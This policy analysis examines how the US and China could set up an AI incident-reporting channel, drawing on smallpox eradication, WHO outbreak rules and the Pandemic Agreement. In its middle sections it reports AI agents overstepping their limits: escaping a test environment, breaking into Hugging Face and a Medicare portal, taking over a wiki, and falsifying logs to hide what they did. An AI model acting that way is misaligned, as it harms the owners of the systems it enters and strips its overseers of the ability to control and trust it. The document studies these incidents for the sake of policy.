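The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated much more successfully against smallpox. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that WHO eradicate the disease worldwide. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States paid for a campaign in West and Central Africa, and an American, D. A. Henderson, ran WHO's intensified eradication programme from 1967. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

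Smallpox was unusually easy to cooperate on. Most patients developed an unmistakable rash, the virus had no animal host, and a cheap vaccine gave years of protection. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop travellers from reintroducing the disease and to stop paying for routine vaccination at home. Neither had to give up a weapon or restrain an industry. A donated dose protected someone whether or not the other superpower kept its word, so the two could cooperate without much trust.

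Some governments still concealed cases during the campaign, including Iran and Somalia, which both hid outbreaks in the 1970s. Health workers offered cash rewards for reporting a case, which gave ordinary people a reason to speak up, unlike the doctor in Wuhan, who had strong reasons to keep quiet. Independent commissions also checked each region before certifying that it was free of smallpox.

The Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox while preparing to use the virus in war. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet weapons organisation Biopreparat, said after defecting that the country had produced the virus by the ton. The end of vaccination made the virus a more effective weapon because fewer people were immune.

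### The Pandemic Agreement

In 2021 the Panel urged governments to adopt a new pandemic convention within six months, but they took four years. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, with China's support and without the United States. Countries still can't sign it, because negotiators have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. They had aimed to finish it by WHO's annual assembly in May 2026.

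Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they made during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. The same dispute arose in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird-flu samples, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. Developing countries want firm guarantees this time, while countries with large drug industries worry about the burden on their companies.

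The bargain would address a weakness of the notification rule by giving countries something in return for information. But the long negotiations show how hard it is to agree on what they should receive. For AI, China might ask for relief from American export controls in return for incident reports, and Washington is unlikely to agree to that trade.

### Is AI more like a pathogen or a missile?

Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that people have judged the US-China talks against the wrong model. The usual comparison is with the nuclear hotline, which Yang thinks fits only part of the problem, because a few states hold nuclear weapons, in known places and under clear chains of command, while AI models spread widely among companies and individuals. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic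 in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang wants an early-warning system and criticises the new incident channel because, by several accounts, it is just an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff.

Yang is right that an incident could begin almost anywhere, though one marketplace is only a rough guide to how people use AI in general. The criticism of the channel also seems fair, because two senior officials with many other duties are unlikely to recognise the early signs of a technical problem. In Wuhan, clinicians spotted the early signs of the outbreak within days.

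The health system already had permanent contact offices, technical experts and written criteria, yet important information still arrived late. The incentive to hide an AI incident may be even stronger because, unlike a virus, an AI model is a commercial product. A company that reported an incident could lose customers and might reveal something about its best model to a rival. AI incidents can also be easier to hide. An infected traveller from Wuhan turned up in Thailand within two weeks of the first notices. A model that escaped its developer's control might leave no such trace unless it attacked an outside organisation, as the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face did.

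A system modelled on disease surveillance would also be too slow for some emergencies. If an AI system seemed to be attacking a country's military networks, that country's leaders might need an answer within minutes. The two governments would still need something like a hotline for such emergencies, alongside a technical channel for slower problems.

AI also has no equivalent of WHO. In January 2020 WHO asked China difficult questions about the outbreak, and China could answer without reporting directly to a rival. On a channel between two governments, Washington and Beijing would have to question each other directly. They could still adopt a version of WHO's power to request information. If either government heard about an incident from a company, a journalist or a third country, it could send a query, and the other would have to give an initial reply within 24 hours. Neither would then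 have to rely entirely on the other to volunteer bad news.

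## Which AI incidents should one country report to the other?

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. It will be the first place where the two governments need to write down a shared threshold, because officials on one side have to know which AI accidents to report, and officials on the other have to know how alarmed to be by a report.

Public statements promise swift warnings of serious incidents but don't explain which incidents qualify, who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out. When the United States first proposed alerts for national security incidents, Beijing did not say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week, both governments had agreed to a channel for "AI incidents", with no mention of national security.

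Trump and Xi don't seem to have settled in Shenzhen which AI incidents their countries should report to each other. Trump said there that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

### Two break-ins and how long they took to report

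In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual restrictions loosened. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for secret information that would help them pass. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

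The other case began a month earlier but came to light later. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Most of the dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

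| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and senior cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
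| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

Most of the delay came before any government knew about the breach. OpenAI itself didn't know for up to 54 days, and it found the breach only by going back over billions of old test and training runs. It then waited about four more weeks before telling Australia. A rule that gave governments 24 hours to pass on what they learned would not have shortened those 83 days. Closer monitoring by the Australian government would not have made up for the delay either, at least with its existing systems, which missed the breach entirely. The official inquiry will look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

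The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for a day and a half. The delay happened because nobody had agreed on where to send such a message. Mistrust was not the cause, since Australia is a close American ally and OpenAI was offering to help. Even after reading the email, ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). An alert between Washington and Beijing would therefore need engineers available to answer questions about it.

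### Where experts would set the trigger

Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Officials could apply this test quickly because they would not have to estimate the damage. It would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and the Australian one if the portal had been Chinese. But it would also cover many trivial events, and officials could miss a serious warning among them.

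Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would limit the number of alerts. But this threshold would probably have excluded the Australian breach, and perhaps the one at Hugging Face, although both were useful warnings of what agents could do. It also means waiting until the harm is clear, when the other government may already be drawing its own conclusions.

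Melanie Sisson sorts incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure, she would want both leaders to be told quickly. Officials could use this to decide how senior the recipient of a warning should be, but they would still need to set how serious an incident must be before they send one.

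The most detailed public design is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They would count an event only if it endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". Neither break-in clearly meets that standard. But they also want the two sides to exchange routine technical information between emergencies to keep the channel working. Combining this exchange with Triolo's trigger would solve much of the volume problem. Officials could put minor break-ins in a regular bulletin and save urgent alerts for events that caused serious harm or might look like an attack.

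### Proving that nobody ordered it

Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, imagined AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted in The Straits Times). Mistaking an accident for an attack could be very dangerous because American nuclear policy leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences, which might include cyberattacks (Al-Sayed 2026, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*).

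A denial is weak evidence, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing, because an attacker would rarely reveal its own attack. OpenAI gave Australia such a warning and described the weakness the agent had found. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim reported the intrusion before the party responsible did. If the platform had been Chinese, Beijing would have faced a sophisticated, unexplained intrusion for at least five days.

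Technical records could support a denial, but the agents in that case had falsified logs. Records can also reveal what a model can do, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

In the worst cases, such as interference with a nuclear command network, the two governments might have only minutes for any of this, according to experts cited by The Straits Times. Since OpenAI's staff took days to notice their own agents, Washington might well learn of such an incident from a question Beijing sends over the channel. Beijing would have to accept "we don't know yet" as a first reply, and Washington would need a way to find out within minutes whose system it was and have it shut down.

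Karson and Koh would use other channels for clearly adversarial incidents that have been traced to a state. That makes sense once it is clear who was responsible. In the first hours it usually won't be, so the reporting channel would have to accept reports of incidents that might turn out to be deliberate.

### The four outbreak questions, adapted

Governments could borrow the World Health Organization's rule for disease outbreaks, under which a country must report an event if at least two of four answers are yes. An AI version might ask:

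1. Is the impact serious?
2. Did the AI system behave in an unusual or unexpected way?
3. Has the incident crossed a border, or could it?
4. Could another government mistake it for a deliberate attack?

The fourth question replaces the one about travel and trade restrictions. Both concern how other countries might react, and for AI the most dangerous reaction would be retaliation for an act that nobody ordered.

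| Question | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes if a break-in at a major platform is enough; no if someone must suffer physical harm or large losses | No, going by the harm done |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes, unless "unusual" means "new" |
| Crosses a border? | Yes if foreign users count; otherwise unclear | Yes |
| Mistakable for an attack? | Unlikely, since both companies operate in the United States | Unlikely between allies |

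The Australian breach gets a yes on two questions, while the Hugging Face breach gets only one yes that doesn't depend on the rule's wording. The US government would therefore have had to report the smaller incident but not necessarily the larger one. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact on his country "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, whereas OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "unprecedented". This result fits the rule's purpose of warning other countries, since only the Australian breach clearly involved one. If both targets had been Chinese, both incidents would have qualified easily, because the answer to the fourth question would probably have been yes as well.

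The word "unusual" could still exclude incidents that should be reported. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site, and the company chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. By that reasoning, the Australian breach was no longer unusual by August, because OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The breach would then get only one yes, and nobody would have to report it. An accident is no less dangerous because it has happened before, so "unintended" would be a better word.

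"Serious" has a similar problem, because it could refer to the harm an incident caused or to the harm it could easily have caused. Only the second meaning covers near misses, which countries can learn from without suffering the harm.

A near miss between the two countries is a harder test. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military prepared to intercept the ship by force. By the four questions, Washington should have reported the incident to Beijing, because it could have been very serious, it involved another country's ship, and Beijing would have taken an interception as deliberate. But it is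 hard to imagine any government doing so, because that would expose its intelligence work. The agreement should state whether it covers a government's own use of AI, or each side may assume that the other has promised more than it has.

Some AI incidents should trigger a report automatically, as a case of smallpox does. These include an AI agent entering a nuclear command network and, probably, the theft of a leading model's weights.

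### Who sits at each end

People most often suggest the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a model. It grew out of a US-Soviet agreement of 1987, and its American and Russian offices exchange short, formatted messages around the clock about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed thinks a fixed format could be useful for AI because officials would have to settle practical questions in advance. Her main reservation is that the nuclear centers report on governments' own actions, whereas a government may know nothing about an experiment inside a private company.

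Karson and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical staff. The State Department would lead for the United States, with support from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts tend to be among the first to suffer when relations worsen. The existing defence telephone link also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Jiang would add a separate military hotline for AI incidents, which may be necessary for the armed forces to communicate quickly.

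### What companies must tell their own governments

A government cannot report an incident it does not know about, so Triolo thinks both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then should set a threshold for telling each other.

Federal oversight in the United States is mostly voluntary, and Al-Sayed notes that some of the recent hacks became known only because companies reported themselves. In September OpenAI was still working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. California, however, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly requires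 death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. That might include the falsified logs at Hugging Face, but the Australian breach would almost certainly fall outside the definition. If the breach had been covered, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it sent the email.

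Chinese deadlines are much shorter. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have four. The rules grade incidents by the damage to networks, data and services, so they work best when the Chinese organisation is the victim. A Chinese platform in Hugging Face's position would have had to tell the authorities the same day. It is less clear that a Chinese developer would have to report a break-in by its own agent at a foreign website, the kind of incident the US government would most want to know about. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents of this sort months after they happened.

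OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for telling the public. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face case would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A company understandably needs longer to investigate a complicated break-in, but the other government should hear about the most serious cases soonest, through a short first notice with the details to follow.

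Karson and Koh agree that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would set up the channel anyway because waiting could take too long. They are right about the channel, since the victim of an intrusion can use it to ask questions from the first day, whatever companies elsewhere have to disclose. But until developers have a legal duty to tell their own government about incidents quickly, including those that cause harm abroad, either government could keep a promise to report incidents to the other and still send its warning three months late.

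## What stands in the way of a joint definition?

A week before Xi's state visit in September 2026, Trump's advisers still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China on AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). The two governments have since announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but they have no common definition of a dangerous model. Most of the obstacles would block only an agreement that limits what companies may build, though a few could also stop much smaller steps.

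### The American lead

American officials want to stay ahead in AI, and Chinese officials want to catch up. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (May 2026) that China was eight months behind and that models were doubling in capability every four months. That would make the best American models about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) calls the leading Chinese models "nearly as powerful", and both descriptions could be right because capability has no agreed unit.

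The gap in computing power is wider. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. This figure understates what Chinese companies can use, since they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. The shortage may not last. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites analysts who give the United States 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese industry with enough computing power.

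How much the gap matters depends on what a threshold would require. If companies had to stop at a fixed level of capability, American companies would stop first and Chinese ones would catch up about eight months later. If everyone had to stop where they are now, China would remain behind. The United States would therefore have a strong reason to refuse the first rule, and China the second. But if crossing the threshold only required a company to add safeguards, or its government to warn the other, neither country's position would change much.

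Neither government seems interested in stopping AI development. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow it, and Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race. Chan writes that Chinese companies and officials think AI is still a long way from improving itself beyond human control, so they see little reason to slow down because of that risk.

But the Chinese government has its own fears about AI. In September its spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. Competition rules out a joint pause for now but leaves room for limits on what terrorists can get from a model.

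### Chips and the Nvidia affair

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on those chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That roughly equals the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Suppliers also need licences to send certain chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

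The rule is a kind of compute threshold, but the United States set it alone. It limits how much computing power a Chinese company can access, regardless of what the company's models can do or whether it has run or passed any safety tests.

The rule followed a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China. The Associated Press story *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) says he resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government was investigating over suspected chip smuggling. According to the story, American authorities suspect that the former executive worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports.

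The affair exposed a dispute within the US government. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to protect relations with China, and that Trump said he understood both sides. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the new rule. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent pushed it through. Bessent also leads the US side in the AI talks, so Chinese negotiators will find it hard to believe that chips and safety are separate subjects.

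According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November and said the new US chip rule went against the leaders' understandings. But when Trump landed in Shenzhen the next day, Xi met him at the airport and hugged him. According to the newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Chinese officials blamed the latest curbs on divisions within the administration, which gave them a reason to stay close to the president. The Chinese account of the summit still promised more cooperation on AI.

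Washington has tried to keep chips out of the AI talks. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda in September, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. McGuire supports this separation, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, who disagree with him about much else. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

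Such a deal might be worth less to Beijing than it seems. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies, but Beijing held up the purchases while officials argued about becoming dependent on American technology, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. If American negotiators leave chips out, though, they have little else to offer for a Chinese concession, so they will mostly get commitments that China already wants to make.

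### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of systematically distilling American models. Beijing calls the accusations groundless and has threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese companies over them. It has also begun to argue that banning distillation would be an unfair trading practice, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

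This dispute makes it harder to compare tests, because questioning a model at length reveals a great deal both to evaluators and to anyone trying to copy it. Singer therefore proposes that the two sides discuss how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave, but not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or any specialist biological knowledge they feed into a model. Evaluators could still write a joint test under these limits, as long as neither country had to open its best closed models to the other.

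### Is safety a cover for something else?

Chinese commentators suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. Before the September talks, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety could become another tool of containment, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). A research centre at Fudan University describes the American debate as a choice between keeping technological dominance and stopping China from catching up. It points to an article in which Anthropic urged the United States to slow Chinese AI development. Anthropic published the article on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing agreeing to AI talks. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for American laboratories to slow down, the state newspaper China Daily called his appeal a "self-serving bid for profit".

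Chinese officials' suspicion is understandable. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and say the United States must protect its lead, while also asking for China's cooperation on safety. The companies could sincerely hold both positions, but a Chinese official can't easily tell whether they do.

American critics, in turn, suspect China's motives. McGuire thinks Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up, and he cites the Chinese delegation's complaints in Geneva about export controls. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, and the Asia Society notes that in Washington this can sound like a request for American technology. Critics can also point to Chinese companies' safety record. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the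 past year, according to Concordia AI figures cited by The Korea Times. But the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, so at least some of the Chinese interest in safety is real.

Suspicion can also fade quickly when a danger looks real. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese officials first treated Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. By the May summit, they worried that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed.

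*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials support talks partly because they would reveal China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who will say very little. Suspicion this strong probably rules out inspections and shared access to models. It is less of an obstacle to warnings about accidents, which each country would want to receive even from a rival it distrusts.

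### The same words, read differently

After the Beijing summit in May, both governments said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* compares their accounts. The White House added "fairness and reciprocity" and mostly listed trade deals. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said stability included respect for China's "core interests", which for Beijing means Taiwan above all. The White House's fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. Harding proposes another definition of stability, the absence of coercive Chinese behaviour.

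The promised action plan for "strategic stability" may cover the AI dialogue. If it does, China could say that an American arms sale to Taiwan had broken the understanding the talks were based on.

"Malicious use" has a similar problem. Xi has used the phrase for a danger that countries should prevent together, and Americans usually take it to mean use by terrorists and criminals. But the United States has also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If the two governments promised to prevent malicious use without defining it, Washington could argue that the promise covered such distillation, and Beijing would disagree. "Secure and controllable" is no clearer, since Kimmel warned that it can mean protecting a country's own technology industry.

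Liu calls the wording on strategic stability a "mutually useful ambiguity", because both presidents could claim success. Ambiguity is less useful in a threshold, because an evaluator has to decide whether a model has crossed it. Negotiators could avoid most of the ambiguity by specifying a test and a score instead of using such phrases.

### Open-weight models

Chinese developers favour open release partly because it spreads their models through other countries' technology. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now use a Chinese model as their base, according to the Trivium China Podcast. American policy has helped them spread. The Asia Society notes that when the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, companies and governments elsewhere had a new reason to consider Chinese models that Washington could not cut off.

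An agreement that restricted publication would therefore threaten much of China's AI strategy. The United States is also poorly placed to ask for one. The Trump administration's AI plan praises the "geostrategic value" of open models, and Bessent said in September that American companies should build more of them to compete with China. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two countries work together on making open models more secure, because nobody yet knows how to stop users from removing the safeguards. That research would be useful, but it would not define a joint threshold.

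Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a research firm, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's view of open release. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, she expects it would then close off its models without explaining what had happened. Closing them might reduce the danger, but other countries would learn little from the incident. For now, open release is an obstacle to any joint rule on publishing models, but not to a joint test, because a developer can test a model before release and still publish the weights.

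### Those who can test and those who can decide

The Asia Society argues that bureaucracy may hold back agreement before mistrust does. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models mostly lack the power to act on the results, and the officials with that power lack the skill to test.

| Body | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
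| CAISI (US) | The government's largest group of model evaluators | Power over releases |
| National Security Agency (US) | Cyber expertise and political weight | A natural place in early talks with China, since it is an intelligence agency |
| Treasury (US) | Leadership of the talks and access to Trump | A large staff or a history of AI work |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Its own tests for extreme risks | Authority to negotiate or regulate |
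| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Power to require security assessments before public launch | A specialised evaluator of frontier risks |
| Foreign ministry (China) | The right to speak for China abroad | Technical staff, and the rank to direct other ministries |

The United States has no official who decides whether an AI model is too dangerous, which leaves China without a clear person to approach. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had previously worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, replaced him. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the new executive order into effect. The Office of the National Cyber Director was also trying to take the lead on advanced models, although its main work is defending networks.

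An American official would have the same problem in Beijing. The planning commission, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the security services all have some responsibility for AI, but none specialises in judging the most advanced models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence belongs to the Chinese network of safety institutions, but the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would make its participation awkward. China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. But according to the analyst Poe Zhao in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express), no independent evaluator has a continuing right to work inside a Chinese laboratory while it trains a model. American law does not grant that right either, although Amodei has proposed it.

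The Asia Society concludes that an endorsement from the presidents, without agencies to carry it out, "produces a channel rather than a process". This fits the record so far, since the presidents have created a dialogue and a channel but no shared test. Still, the agencies may not have to come first, because the Asia Society expects the talks to push China to concentrate its testing in fewer, stronger bodies. It thinks useful results will take one or two years. The two countries could agree on a list of terms fairly early in that process, but a joint threshold would have to wait until someone in each country can announce that a model has crossed it and act in response.

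### A threshold nobody may see

The American benchmark for advanced cyber models is classified, and Chinese officials presumably have similar secrets, so a joint threshold for cyber capabilities is unlikely. The two governments could write a separate public test, but one that was safe to publish might leave out the most dangerous skills.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle in biology, where developers already publish the general wording of their thresholds. Singer cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks were similar to his company's. If evaluators can reach similar results separately, they may be able to agree on a threshold while keeping their most sensitive questions secret.

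### Pressure first, or talks first

McGuire thinks China will not accept serious limits under present conditions. He argues that Beijing cares more about falling further behind than about what terrorists might do with AI, and that it would regard limits on its models as a form of arms control, which its military strategists see as a way for strong powers to protect their advantages. Like Lewis, he points to the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements within nine months, but Chinese leaders have never had such a scare.

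McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could let China catch up and hope that it behaves well, wait for an AI disaster, or widen the gap. He prefers the last. The United States could extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24 by closing the loopholes in its chip controls. He thinks China would then find American AI so threatening that it would accept limits in exchange for modest American ones, and that it would comply because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating. He does not oppose talks in the meantime, provided they cover only safety.

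Harding is more concerned about what Washington might concede. He notes that after the May summit, China was slow to buy the soybeans it had promised, and a deal for Boeing aircraft was reportedly collapsing. If China is unreliable about purchases that anyone can count, American officials have good reason to doubt its promises about software. He would judge summits by what China does afterwards and reject any deal that weakens chip controls. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, goes further, seeing no point in commitments that nobody can verify. Verification would be a much bigger problem for a limit on development than for an exchange of warnings.

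The main weakness in McGuire's plan is that a larger AI gap could make China less willing to accept limits, as being behind in nuclear weapons has done. His plan also requires an American president with a two-year lead to accept some limits on American AI, and Trump has refused to consider slowing down with a much smaller lead. Chip controls may also work less well than McGuire expects. According to The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that they have already failed and that Washington should seek a safety agreement instead.

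Supporters of engagement start with precautions that each country would take for its own sake. MacCarthy and Schonander favour an exchange of methods in which neither side's precautions would depend on the other's, so neither would lose anything if the other cheated. This answers much of Harding's objection, because China would have no bargain to break. Singer adds that China's safety testing has improved since 2024, and that a model built in either country can cause a catastrophe in both. He compares the proposed tests to crash tests for cars, and wants AI companies to advise American negotiators so that the negotiators don't give away trade secrets.

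Others want to move faster. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo wants Washington to consider helping China use advanced AI to defend its critical infrastructure. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) warns that people may remember the September summit as a "fatal blunder" because the leaders chose ceremony over action.

Under the cautious approach, experts could exchange methods for years without agreeing on a limit. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this weakness, and do not think the talks should aim even for shared norms. Their plan is still the better place to start, because evaluators would need to understand each other's tests before they could set a joint threshold, and little would be lost if China turned out to be acting in bad faith. The pressure McGuire favors might conceivably produce a stronger agreement later, but it would leave the two governments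 without a definition in the meantime.

Since November, the United States has been following something close to McGuire's policy, tightening chip controls while holding safety talks. The friendly meeting in Shenzhen suggests that China will tolerate this combination, at least for a while. There is no sign yet that this approach has made China more willing to accept limits.

### What could stop even a modest agreement

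The two governments negotiated their September commitments despite the AI race, the distillation dispute, open-weight models, secrecy and deep suspicion, so these obstacles do not prevent every agreement. They mainly hinder agreement on limits on development, restrictions on open release and access to each other's models. The lack of capable institutions is more serious, because even an incident channel needs someone at each end who understands the message and can act on it.

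A political decision to suspend the talks would stop all their work, including work on a common vocabulary. China has suspended talks before over Taiwan, and the chip dispute could give it another reason. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, shortly after a new US Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats are signalling a push for stricter chip controls. Since the trade negotiators also run the AI dialogue, Beijing could easily cancel an AI safety meeting to protest against chip controls.

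## Could either country check that the other respects a threshold?

How much verification an AI threshold needs depends on what a government could gain by breaking it. In the simplest calculation, a government keeps its word when:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a government gains 10 units from cheating and loses 40 if it is caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 25% (10 ÷ 40). No single method has to reach that level, because three independent methods that each have a 10% chance of catching a cheat would together catch one about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). But if the same trick would defeat all three, the chance stays at 10%.

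The calculation leaves out a lot. If a country expected a secret model to give it a decisive military lead worth 100, a penalty of 40 would not deter it, even if detection were certain. Somebody also has to impose the penalty. And monitors make mistakes, so an honest government might decide not to join for fear of false accusations.

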